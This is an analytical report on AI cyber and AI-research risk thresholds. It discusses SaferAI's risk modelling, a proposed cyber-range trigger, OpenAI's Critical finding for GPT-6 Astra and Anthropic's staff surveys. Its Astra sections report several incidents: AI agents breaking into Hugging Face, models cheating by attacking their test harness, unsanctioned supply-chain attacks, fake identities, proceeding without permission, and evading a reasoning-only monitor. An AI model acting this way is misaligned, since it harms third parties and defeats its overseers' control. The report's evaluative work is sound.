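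A risk estimate can inform a decision without settling it. If the estimate exceeded the limit, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run deeper tests. Koessler and colleagues would also let a company keep a capability threshold that seems too lax if the capability has large benefits or there is good reason to distrust the estimate. This is sensible while the estimates are poor, but it gives companies back some of the discretion that a harm limit was supposed to remove.

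### How to build a risk model

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, explain how to build the risk model this approach needs in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They tested their method on cyberattacks.

They first choose *scenarios*, each combining a type of attacker, target and attack. Their categories allow 560 combinations. They remove the unrealistic ones and favour those that have been common in the past, leaving nine, from fraud by amateurs to espionage by states. This selection makes the work manageable but could miss new kinds of attack that only AI makes possible.

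Next, they break each scenario into the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. They then split the chance of success into a probability for each phase of the attack, and these multiply because an attacker has to get through every phase. Someone with an 80% chance at each of seven phases would complete 21% of attacks. Help with one difficult phase can therefore raise the success rate a lot, while help with a phase that attackers already manage makes little difference.

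They then estimate the *baseline*, the harm these attackers would do without useful AI, from crime statistics, incident reports and expert advice. To test whether their reviewers were checking the numbers, they gave one reviewer 12 probabilities and secretly falsified three, along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three, which is encouraging, though they tested only one reviewer this way.

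To connect the baseline to AI, they need an *indicator*, a measurement of what an AI model can do. They use benchmarks because these are cheap to run on each new model. A suitable benchmark has to be relevant to the attack, trusted by other researchers, and hard enough that no model has mastered it. They chose two benchmarks with 40 tasks each. Cybench consists of exercises from hacking competitions, and BountyBench consists of real software flaws that companies had paid people to find.

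No data show how a benchmark score translates into crime, so experts have to estimate this. The organisers pick about five tasks of increasing difficulty from a benchmark. For each task, they ask the experts to imagine that criminals have an AI model that can reliably do that task and all easier ones, but usually fails at harder ones. The experts then estimate, for example, how many groups would attack or how often they would get through a certain phase of the attack.

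The experts answer using the *IDEA protocol*, a version of the Delphi method whose name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert first studies the question and answers alone. They then meet to discuss their answers and reasons, and each privately gives a second answer. The organisers combine only the second answers. For every quantity, an expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, and says how confident they are that the true value lies in that range. Letting experts state their own confidence, instead of asking everyone for a 90% range, is meant to reduce overconfidence.

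Finally, a computer simulation combines the answers. In each round, it picks one expert at random and draws a value for every quantity from that expert's ranges. With invented numbers, one round might give 40 criminal groups, 30 attempts per group each year, a 5% chance of success and $200,000 of damage per success, which comes to $12 million a year. The next round might use a more pessimistic expert's ranges and give $90 million. After many rounds, the results show how likely each level of damage is. Someone setting a threshold could then say that an AI model with a certain score has a 90% chance of causing more than $1 billion in damage a year.

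Murray and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications. The nine scenarios don't cover the total risk from cyberattacks. The experts' ranges describe uncertainty about averages, so the simulation probably understates rare disasters. The simulation also doesn't automatically increase the number of attackers when attacks become easier, though easier attacks would presumably tempt more people.

### Nine experts on ransomware

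SaferAI has used this full procedure with human experts for one scenario, in which a criminal group attacks small firms with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited agreed to take part. Each had to estimate ten quantities at five levels of AI capability, with a range and reasons for each of the 50 estimates. To keep the number to 50, the organisers left out any phase of the attack at which attackers without AI already succeed at least 85% of the time.

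The experts' combined risk estimate rose with each harder task the imagined AI model could do. They disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack than about the probability of success at each phase. As the imagined model became more capable, their estimates of these quantities spread further apart, but their estimates of the probabilities did not.

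Part of the difference arises because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit. But the experts also agreed most closely on the chance of success, the part of the harm formula that capability tests mainly help to estimate.

A small number of very high results also pulled up the simulated average damage, which was higher than at least three-quarters of the individual results. The simulation gives all nine experts equal weight, which has the same effect as averaging the five forecasts in the invented epidemic example, where one person supplied most of the total. Someone who compared only the average with a harm limit might not realise how much it depended on a few extreme answers.

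Murray and colleagues measured how consistently each expert gave wider ranges for answers further from their colleagues' view, which they had more reason to doubt. On a scale where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect match, the nine experts scored from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. Some of them were about as sure of their unusual answers as of their ordinary ones. The width of a range is therefore a poor guide to how much to trust an answer, though this doesn't show that the unusual answers were wrong.

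Some answers also showed signs of carelessness or fatigue. One expert's figure for attackers with AI was only a third of the baseline without it. Another gave the same answer at all five levels of capability.

Because human experts take a lot of time, SaferAI also tried replacing them with an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which played five invented cybersecurity specialists. In the ransomware scenario, its probabilities were on average within 6% of the human experts'. But its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the model's. A company allowed to choose who makes the estimates could therefore get a much lower answer without anyone lying, which is the kind of problem Koessler and colleagues warned about.

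Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The numbers are still useful because, unlike a phrase such as "significantly increases risk", they can turn out to be wrong. According to their paper on the method, one of their risk models predicts a large rise in ransomware attacks per criminal group once AI models master BountyBench. They expect the rise to be big enough for security firms to notice. If the firms see no such rise, the estimates need revising.

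### The $1 billion calculation

Anterola and colleagues take the same approach further in their July 2026 paper and propose a common minimum threshold for all companies. They also propose a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, but think the evidence on biological weapons is too limited to support a numerical one.

They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this among ten kinds of attack, choosing the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per success for each so that the total is $500 billion. They then estimate how many attempts an openly available AI model would add and how often those would succeed.

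Take their figures for ransomware and similar attacks on large companies. They assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI and $4 million in damage per success. They also assume that AI adds 10% more attempts, and that 60% of these succeed:

5,000 extra attempts × 60% × $4 million = $12 billion a year.

The 60% is the share of runs in which Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model used in the calculation, completed a simulated attack on a company network. The other figures in this example are Anterola and colleagues' own assumptions, as are nearly all the detailed inputs, which they describe as "author-calibrated priors". They did not put these numbers to a panel of experts or run a simulation to show the uncertainty. The total for all ten kinds of attack is $67.9 billion a year.

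| Kinds of attack | Estimated added harm per year | Depends on the simulated attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Common fraud, simple malicious software and ransomware against small firms | $49.65 billion | No |
| Ransomware and data theft at large companies | $18 billion | Yes |
| Attacks that need rare skills or a state's resources | $0.25 billion | No |

Nearly three-quarters of the total comes from common crimes, and performance on the simulated attack doesn't affect that part. According to Anterola and colleagues, on the same assumptions, an AI model that never completed the attack would still add about $49.9 billion a year in expected harm, and one that completed it 20% of the time would add $55.9 billion. The total therefore mostly reflects fraud rather than the skill that the proposed threshold tests.

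Anterola and colleagues used a success rate of 60%, but they also have a second estimate. Multiplying the probabilities for each phase of SaferAI's ransomware scenario gives 8.4%, about a seventh as high. They call the discrepancy an open question. Using 8.4% would have cut the estimated harm to large companies from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion, but the total would still have been about $52 billion.

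Two omissions could change the total more. The calculation includes only the extra attempts, not any help that AI gives to existing attackers. If AI also raised the success rate of the 50,000 existing attempts on large companies from 50% to 60%, the added harm in that category would be $32 billion a year instead of $12 billion. The calculation also leaves out the use of AI for defence, which Anterola and colleagues think is most advanced against common crimes. They estimate that if defensive AI prevented 75% of the added harm from those crimes, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

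### How much access would have to fall

The $67.9 billion estimate assumes that anyone can use the AI model through the company's servers. For other kinds of release, Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm by a number that represents how exposed the world is to misuse of the model.

| How the company releases the model | Multiplier | Estimated added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download the weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
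| Anyone can use it online | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone can use it online, with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Only vetted users have access | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Only the company's staff have access | about 0 | less than $0.01 billion |

Some multipliers vary with the attacker. For access limited to vetted users, the multiplier is 0.001 for low-skilled criminals, who would rarely pass the checks, and 0.09 for states, which can pose as legitimate customers.

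To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, a company would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of what it would be with public access ($1 billion ÷ $67.9 billion). Vetting, monitoring, refusals and protection of the weights would together have to prevent about 98.5% of the added harm, which is not the same as limiting access to 1.5% of users.

The 1.5% depends on the accuracy of its inputs, such as the annual cost of cybercrime. The required level is about 7.4% if that cost is $100 billion and about 0.7% if it is $1 trillion. The conclusion that vetted access is safe enough is even less secure, because it depends on multipliers for which Anterola and colleagues cite no source. It would be wrong if those multipliers were a little over three times too low. They say outsiders should treat the 1.5% as a target for an audit and should not assume that any existing vetting scheme meets it.

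They are more confident that public access would cause over $1 billion in added harm, because the estimate is $13.6 billion even if cybercrime costs only $100 billion a year. But this range reflects only uncertainty about the cost of cybercrime. Their assumptions about how many attacks AI adds and how often those succeed stay the same across the range.

The $1 billion figure is also open to question. It comes from California's Senate Bill 53, which applies it to property damage from a single incident. Anterola and colleagues compare it with the total cost of a year's attacks worldwide, most of them small frauds. They acknowledge the mismatch and use the figure only as a rough reference. The space-launch industry avoided this kind of mismatch between a limit and its scope when it merged its three limits. An AI model that raised the cost of cybercrime by 0.2% would reach $1 billion a year,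 even if no single incident came close to the legal definition of a catastrophe.

Working back from $1 billion also doesn't identify a capability threshold. By this calculation, even a model that never completed the simulated attack would have to be restricted, to about 2% of public exposure instead of 1.5%. Anterola and colleagues say their proposed trigger would stand even if the dollar figures changed, because it is based on some models now being able to complete the simulated attack, which none could do before 2026. The harm calculation helps show which kinds of release need scrutiny, but the proposed threshold doesn't come from it.

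### The simulated network attack

The trigger is based on a test in a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network where people or AI models can practise attacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses results from the range, groups the steps into nine milestones to measure partial progress. Only a run that completes the whole attack counts for the trigger.

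Anterola and colleagues propose requiring a company to strengthen its safeguards once its model's success rate on the attack is "distinguishable from zero". Every model would get the same software tools and up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Testers would fix the number of runs in advance.

The latest results Anterola and colleagues list are for two models released in April 2026. The last column below gives the 95% Clopper–Pearson confidence interval for each model's true success rate.

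| Model | Released | Average steps completed | Full completions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 (with 10 million tokens) | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 | 0% to 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | about 11 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
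| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

AISI first reported that Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten runs, and it did so in six in a later evaluation. The average of 22 steps probably comes from the earlier evaluation, because if six runs had completed all 32 steps, the other four would have averaged only seven, fewer than much weaker models managed.

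The results show rapid progress, but there are too few of them to rank the two leading models with confidence. If GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were equally good at the task, a gap as large as two against six would appear by chance about one time in six.

### What ten runs can show

A confidence interval gives the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with a result. For two completions in ten runs, the interval is about 3% to 56%. A model with a true rate at the bottom of that range would complete two or more of ten runs only about 2.5% of the time, and a model with a rate at the top would complete two or fewer equally rarely.

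The same reasoning applies when a model fails every run. A model that could complete the attack 31% of the time would still fail all ten runs in about 2.5% of tests, so ten failures are consistent with any success rate up to 31%. Anterola and colleagues list the success rates of Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex as below 5%. That may be right, but 10 or 15 failures can't establish it. A model would have to fail 72 times in a row to bring the top of the interval below 5%. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* reuses data with only five runs, where five failures would be consistent with success rates up to 52%.

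Anterola and colleagues try to account for chance by applying the trigger only if the lower end of the Clopper–Pearson interval is above zero. They say this stops the decision from depending on a single lucky or unlucky run, but the condition adds nothing to requiring one success. With one completion in ten runs, the lower end of the interval is already 0.25%. It is above zero for one completion in any number of runs, because a model with a true success rate of zero could never complete the attack.

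A condition that made a difference would need a minimum above zero. Suppose the bottom of the interval had to be above 5%.

| Completions in ten runs | 95% interval | At least one success? | Bottom above 0%? | Bottom above 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 31% | No | No | No |
| 1 | 0.25% to 45% | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2 | 3% to 56% | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | 7% to 65% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 26% to 88% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

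Under the 5% rule, Mythos Preview would set off the trigger and GPT-5.5 would not. Anterola and colleagues avoid a minimum like this because any particular figure would be harder to defend than the line between zero and anything above it. But their rule still has a practical cut-off, which depends on how many runs the testers choose to do.

| True success rate | Chance of at least one success in 10 runs | Chance in 50 runs |
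|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 10% | 65% | 99% |
| 20% | 89% | more than 99% |

A model that completes the attack once in every 20 attempts would therefore go undetected in a ten-run test 60% of the time. The proposal requires a company to fix the number of runs in advance, which prevents it from stopping when the results suit it. But the paper doesn't specify a number, and a ten-run test would be much weaker than a 50-run test.

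One success is a reasonable standard for a precautionary trigger. An incapable model can't complete 32 steps by chance, but a scoring error or a loophole in the range could produce a false success, so someone should read the record of the run. The greater danger is that a company treats repeated failures as proof of safety. A better rule would use both ends of the interval. One confirmed success would trigger safeguards, and a company could declare its model below the threshold only if the top of the interval was under a stated level, such as 5%.

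Even 72 failures would be evidence only about the conditions of the test. Raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A model that fails with 100 million tokens might succeed with more, and an attacker isn't bound by the testers' limit. Every run on the range also starts with the same way into the network, which a real attacker would have to find.

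### The case for a common trigger

The best argument for the trigger is that two companies' policies treated similar results differently. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as "High" for cyber risk in April 2026 and added safeguards. Mythos Preview completed the range more often, but it crossed no cyber threshold because Anthropic's policy had none. The 2025 version had listed cyberattacks as a possible danger without settling on a threshold, and the February 2026 version dropped the category. With a common trigger, both models would have required stronger safeguards at the same point, and outsiders could have checked this without knowing how much cybercrime costs or how many criminals would use AI.

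But two models set off this trigger in April 2026, so it can't be used to distinguish between the stronger models that follow. Anterola and colleagues therefore suggest higher levels for models that find unknown software flaws by themselves, and for models that carry out whole attacks on well-defended targets. They think AI has already reached the first level for open-source software, where one system of AI agents found 203 confirmed, previously unknown flaws. They set no pass mark for attacks on well-defended targets, and they think companies can't yet agree on one because only OpenAI has a comparable level, which it calls "Critical".

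## OpenAI's decision that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical cyber level

OpenAI first applied its "Critical" level on 1 September 2026, to GPT-6 Astra, and began releasing the model two days later. Critical is the highest level in OpenAI's framework, under which the company must stop developing such a model unless it has specified strong enough protections.

### What High and Critical mean

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for cyber capability, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyberattacks, for example by "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" (hardened targets have extra protections against attack).

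A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical ...", and do so "without human intervention". Zero-day exploits are working attacks on flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about. The second condition is that the model can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened ..." when given only a general goal.

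The framework doesn't give a number for "many" or a test for "hardened", and almost any widely used program has some protections. The High and Critical levels also overlap. In a post written before any of its models reached High, OpenAI said that High includes "working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems". On that reading, Critical differs mainly in how many systems the model can attack and how little help it needs. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, describes the High threshold as vague and the Critical one as extremely high.

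### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

On the evening of 6 August, OpenAI decided that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), citing several days of internal evaluations and "expert assessments" from unnamed people. As with biological weapons, the company treated the doubt as a reason to act. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated testing environments and stronger protection of the weights, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent.

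Paganini (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Astra Model Over Critical Cybersecurity Risk Concerns*, called this the first time an AI lab had publicly announced that it was slowing a model's development specifically because of cybersecurity. But some of the delay came from an earlier two-week pause in some training, which OpenAI began after its AI agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July. Astra was not involved in that incident.

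As of 18 August, OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. A significant number of Astra workloads also remained paused, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. It restarted the large run on 28 August.

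Four days later, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold. This changed less inside the company than it might seem, because Astra had been under the strictest controls since 7 August. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, reserving the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers.

### The evidence for Critical

OpenAI attributed its change of mind to more evidence and additional evaluations, but it did not date the individual tests, so outsiders can't tell which result was decisive. The fullest account is OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

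Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. This score is weak evidence by itself, because the flaws may have been in Astra's training data. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled and used a different one. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

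A test supervised by OpenAI's experts matched the definition of Critical more closely. They asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. Astra had the source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents to share the work. The experts could check its results and keep the test safe, but could not suggest ideas or steer its research.

After 29 hours, Astra could break out of the browser's sandbox, the barrier that separates web pages from the rest of the computer. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public version, and it did so in another 12 hours. Astra needed less than 12 hours to find a way for an ordinary user to gain full control of the operating system.

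OpenAI's two accounts of the operating-system attack differ. The post of 1 September describes Astra combining several flaws, while the system card describes it using one. The exploit worked either way, but outsiders can't resolve the difference because OpenAI has withheld the technical details.

| Words in the first Critical condition | Evidence from OpenAI's expert-led test | What remains a judgement |
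|---|---|---|
| "many" | One browser and one operating system | How many systems are enough |
| "hardened" | The browser's official release and a hardened version of the operating system | How strong the protections must be |
| "critical systems" | Both products are in wide use | Whether the term means common software or systems such as power-grid controls |
| "without human intervention" | The experts gave no technical guidance | Whether it matters that people supplied the source code and told Astra to switch to the official browser |

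OpenAI's summary of the finding is easier to satisfy than the definition. OpenAI wrote that Astra can exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". The summary uses "well-protected" instead of "hardened", leaves out "critical" and "of all severity levels", and allows for some human involvement. It corresponds to the first condition, and OpenAI did not say whether Astra also met the second.

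### What outside testers found

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking skills, provided evidence on both sides. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in its main test, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The successful attacks used previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. One of them let someone read and change data in a widely used database system without logging in. These results make "many" more plausible than OpenAI's two expert-led attacks do.

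But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded that malicious use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This is the best published reason to think that OpenAI overstated its finding.

The two companies may have set different standards for "hardened". Their tests also differed, since Irregular's had no public internet access and OpenAI's expert-led one did. Seven challenges are too few to show that Astra lacks the skill. If it could solve 41% of challenges that hard, it would still fail all seven about one time in 40.

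There is good published evidence that Astra could attack some hardened systems with little human help, and weaker evidence that it could attack many. OpenAI was still right not to wait for more. Compiling a long list of successful attacks would have made the finding more certain, but in the meantime the company would have been running a possibly Critical model without Critical-level protections.

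Some readers accepted the finding as stated. ThaiCERT's *Preparing for Impact* (2026), from Thailand's computer emergency response team, told system administrators to prepare for changes in AI-driven attacks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that "Critical" refers to what the model can do with suitable tools and access. The public version of Astra, which blocks much of this work, is less capable in practice.

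### Who decided, and what remains unpublished

As with ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advised on the release and the company's leadership made the decision. Under the framework, "leadership" means the chief executive or someone the chief executive chooses. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Irregular and other outsiders supplied evidence but have no vote under the framework.

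OpenAI has not published the group's recommendation, any disagreement within it, or the full report on the safeguards. The company says the report contains details that could help attackers. That is a good reason to withhold exploit methods and the names of products that may still be vulnerable, but a weaker reason to withhold an overall estimate of the remaining risk. OpenAI says it considered three kinds of catastrophe: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in to the financial system that costs billions of dollars. It does not say how likely it thinks any of them is.

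OpenAI's account of the cyber tests also omits the "indicative thresholds" that its framework calls for in automated tests. These are scores, set in advance, that suggest a model may have reached a given level. The system card includes one for each biology test. If OpenAI had given them for the cyber tests, the final finding would still depend on what the framework calls "holistic judgment", but outsiders could see whether the results had surprised the company.

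### Why OpenAI released a Critical model

The Critical level describes what Astra can do without safeguards, while the release decision depends on how much harm it could still cause with safeguards in place. OpenAI considered both the danger that someone might misuse the model and the danger that the model might attack a system without permission.

The main protection against misuse is that most users can't get the model's strongest cyber skills. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model has to produce proof-of-concept exploits, which show that a flaw is real by attacking it. Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue, a form of access for approved defenders. The protection therefore depends heavily on vetting, since an attacker who obtained a defender's account would have a far more useful tool.

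OpenAI also tested the model's refusals with prompts designed to get around them. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber prompts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But if each prompt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who tried ten would have a better than even chance of at least one success. OpenAI therefore adds automated monitoring and account bans, as it does for biology. Four outside companies looked for ways around the combined safeguards and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak. OpenAI's own search did find new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company says it has taken measures against them.

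According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company warned that these protections might also stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. Defenders need proof-of-concept exploits to decide which flaws to fix first, so if OpenAI did overstate Astra's abilities, much of the harm falls on defenders without special access.

The case for release is weaker on the risk that the model itself carries out unauthorised attacks. OpenAI monitors Astra's written reasoning and actions, and can pause a task that looks dangerous, but it acknowledges that harm may occur before the monitor reacts. Astra is also better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra followed instructions about how to reason 93% of the time, compared with 48% for Sol. In another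 test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy. A monitor that saw only Astra's reasoning missed many of the attacks once Astra knew about the monitor, while one that also saw its actions caught them all.

OpenAI argues that Astra is less likely to misbehave. It gave models very hard hacking exercises in which they could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems, as its agents had done in July. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. But AISI reported on 28 September that in its simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such attacks tamper with software that other people will install.

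Both results can be true, because a model may learn to avoid one kind of forbidden shortcut and still take another. OpenAI modelled its test on the July break-in, so the test covered behaviour the company was already trying hard to prevent. On 9 September, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that a lack of observed failures does not show that Astra is reliable in other settings. When OpenAI released Astra, it already had some evidence of the behaviour the institute found, because the card, according to Socket, described outside tests in which Astra attempted simulated supply-chain attacks, created fake identities and sometimes went ahead without permission after asking for it.

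### Whether the release fits the framework

The framework allows OpenAI to release a model at the Critical level if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, including during development. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This threshold is high enough to exclude the $67.9 billion a year in damage that Anterola and colleagues estimated for unrestricted public access to a strong hacking model.

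For Critical cyber capability, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard, but the framework's appendix gives standards only for High. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. When it announced that Astra had reached that level, it still described the update as future work.

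The clause can be read in OpenAI's favour. It doesn't require the company to publish the standard, and the August controls could count as one. OpenAI also had not concluded before 1 September that Astra was Critical, so the duty to halt may not yet have applied.

That reading fits the wording better than the purpose. When a company sets a standard in advance, its model can fail to meet it. OpenAI instead worked out the controls while preparing Astra for release, continued some of the training under them, and then judged for itself that they were sufficient. Koessler and colleagues favour setting limits early to avoid this situation.

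The word "sufficiently" makes the judgement hard to challenge. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argued in 2025 that "sufficiently minimizing" the risk could describe the standard for any dangerous capability, so it doesn't specify how good the safeguards have to be. For Astra, OpenAI published many figures on its safeguards, but no level of protection to compare them with.

OpenAI promised on 18 August to "evolve" the framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described this more bluntly as an admission that the rules were out of date. OpenAI appears not to have published a revised version by early October, but it has kept adding products based on Astra. On 29 September, it added a section to the system card on "dots", always-on agents that use Astra. The framework requires a new review if a change in how people use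 a model means the earlier reports on its capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably apply, but OpenAI again decides when that has happened.

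## Thresholds for AI that automates AI research

OpenAI's experts could watch Astra break into a browser, but nobody can stage a similar demonstration for a model that speeds up AI research, because the speed-up itself harms no one. Anterola and colleagues describe the danger as indirect. Faster progress could give attackers new tools before defences have caught up with the old ones, and leave developers with models they understand less well and struggle to control. Nothing like this has happened before, so Anterola and colleagues don't try to calculate the harm as they did for cyberattacks.

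The companies also hold most of the evidence. Outsiders can test a finished model, but only the developer can see how much of its research the model does and what made the newest model better. The experts it consults are often its own employees, who know the work best but have a stake in the answer. Anthropic publishes only a limited part of its internal data on these questions, for competitive reasons.

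### What counts as crossing the threshold

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all define the danger at least partly by the pace of AI progress. Anterola and colleagues collected their wordings.

| Company | How fast progress must be | Compared with | The part AI must play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (April 2026) | Twice as fast, observed or expected | The pace expected without significant help from AI | Automation is plausibly a substantial cause |
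| OpenAI (April 2025) | Five times as fast, "sustainably for several months" | 2024 | The model causes it |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | "substantially accelerating" | Historical rates | Developers have used the model to speed up their work |

OpenAI's example is a four-week period that produces an improvement as large as the one from its o1 model to o3. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind wordings in the table describe acceleration that is already under way. Anthropic's also covers acceleration that the company only expects, so it could require safeguards before the acceleration happens.

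A model can also reach Anthropic's threshold by being able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Until February 2026, a model only had to be able to do the whole job of one entry-level remote researcher. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February, it said it was in a "gray zone" and thought it highly probable that models would soon cross that threshold. It rewrote its policy the same month. A model that could do every entry-level researcher's job but no senior researcher's would have crossed the old threshold but might not cross the new one.

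The old threshold required Anthropic to show that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing the wrong goals. Anthropic published a report on that risk for Opus 4.6 anyway and has since assessed the risk separately, so the change did not simply remove a safeguard. But this is another case of a company redefining a threshold just as its models came close to it.

### Asking the staff

Anthropic used to rely on automated research tasks, reasoning that a model that failed them could not do an entry-level researcher's job, but its models soon stopped failing. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 on one set of tasks, when only a score below 0.6 would have ruled the capability out. Opus 4.6 then used experimental software tools to make a piece of code run 427 times faster, which Anthropic estimates would take an expert more than 40 hours. With standard tools, it made the code run 190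 times faster, equivalent to less than eight hours of expert work.

Anthropic therefore gave more weight to surveys of its technical staff, which it describes in the system cards for Opus 4.5 and two later models.

| | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Mythos Preview (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff asked | 18, mostly very heavy users | 16, from a wider range of roles | 18 |
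| Question | Can it completely automate a junior researcher's job? | Could it replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools? | Nearly the same |
| First answers | None said yes; two called it a near-complete replacement, with caveats | 11 said unlikely, three said likely and two said it already could | One said it already could; four gave it a 50% chance within three months |
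| Follow-up | None reported | Anthropic contacted the last five | None |
| Reported result | 0 of 18 | 0 of 16 | The first answers |

Anthropic contacted the five people in February because several had given answers that were hard to reconcile, such as saying that the model could replace a researcher but was unlikely to manage a week-long task even with help. According to Anthropic, each of them either had an easier or different threshold in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection.

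METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* corrects this account. One of the five never directly answered the question about the threshold, so 15 people were below 50% and one gave no clear answer. METR expected Anthropic to revise its risk report accordingly.

The February survey had a serious flaw as expert elicitation, because Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied high risk. In the IDEA protocol, which SaferAI used for cyberattacks, every expert gives a second answer. Someone who had said "unlikely" because they were picturing a harder job than an entry-level one had no chance to correct the mistake, so the follow-up could only lower the number of high-risk answers. METR saw summaries of the conversations and found no reason to suspect strong pressure, but it notes that employees may be less willing to give an alarming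 answer in conversation than in a survey.

The answer options were a bigger problem, because the lowest was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. All 16 people could have chosen it while believing the chance was 40%, which is far too high to rule anything out. METR recommends adding an option such as "below 1%", or letting people write any percentage. It also criticises the framing, because the key question appeared in a table labelled as covering capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Based on its own trials with programmers, METR doubts that people accurately judge AI's effect on their work.

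METR still agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the months of public use that had produced no credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. If it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report, it would probably have disagreed.

The April survey was more transparent because Anthropic did not change the answers. But it wrote that it suspected the numbers would fall after a "clarifying dialogue", which in effect assumes the outcome of a conversation it did not have. The raw results barely changed between the two surveys, with five of 16 people giving a high answer in February and five of 18 in April, even though Mythos Preview was much more capable than the earlier model. Either the question is a poor measure of improvement or the samples were too small to show it.

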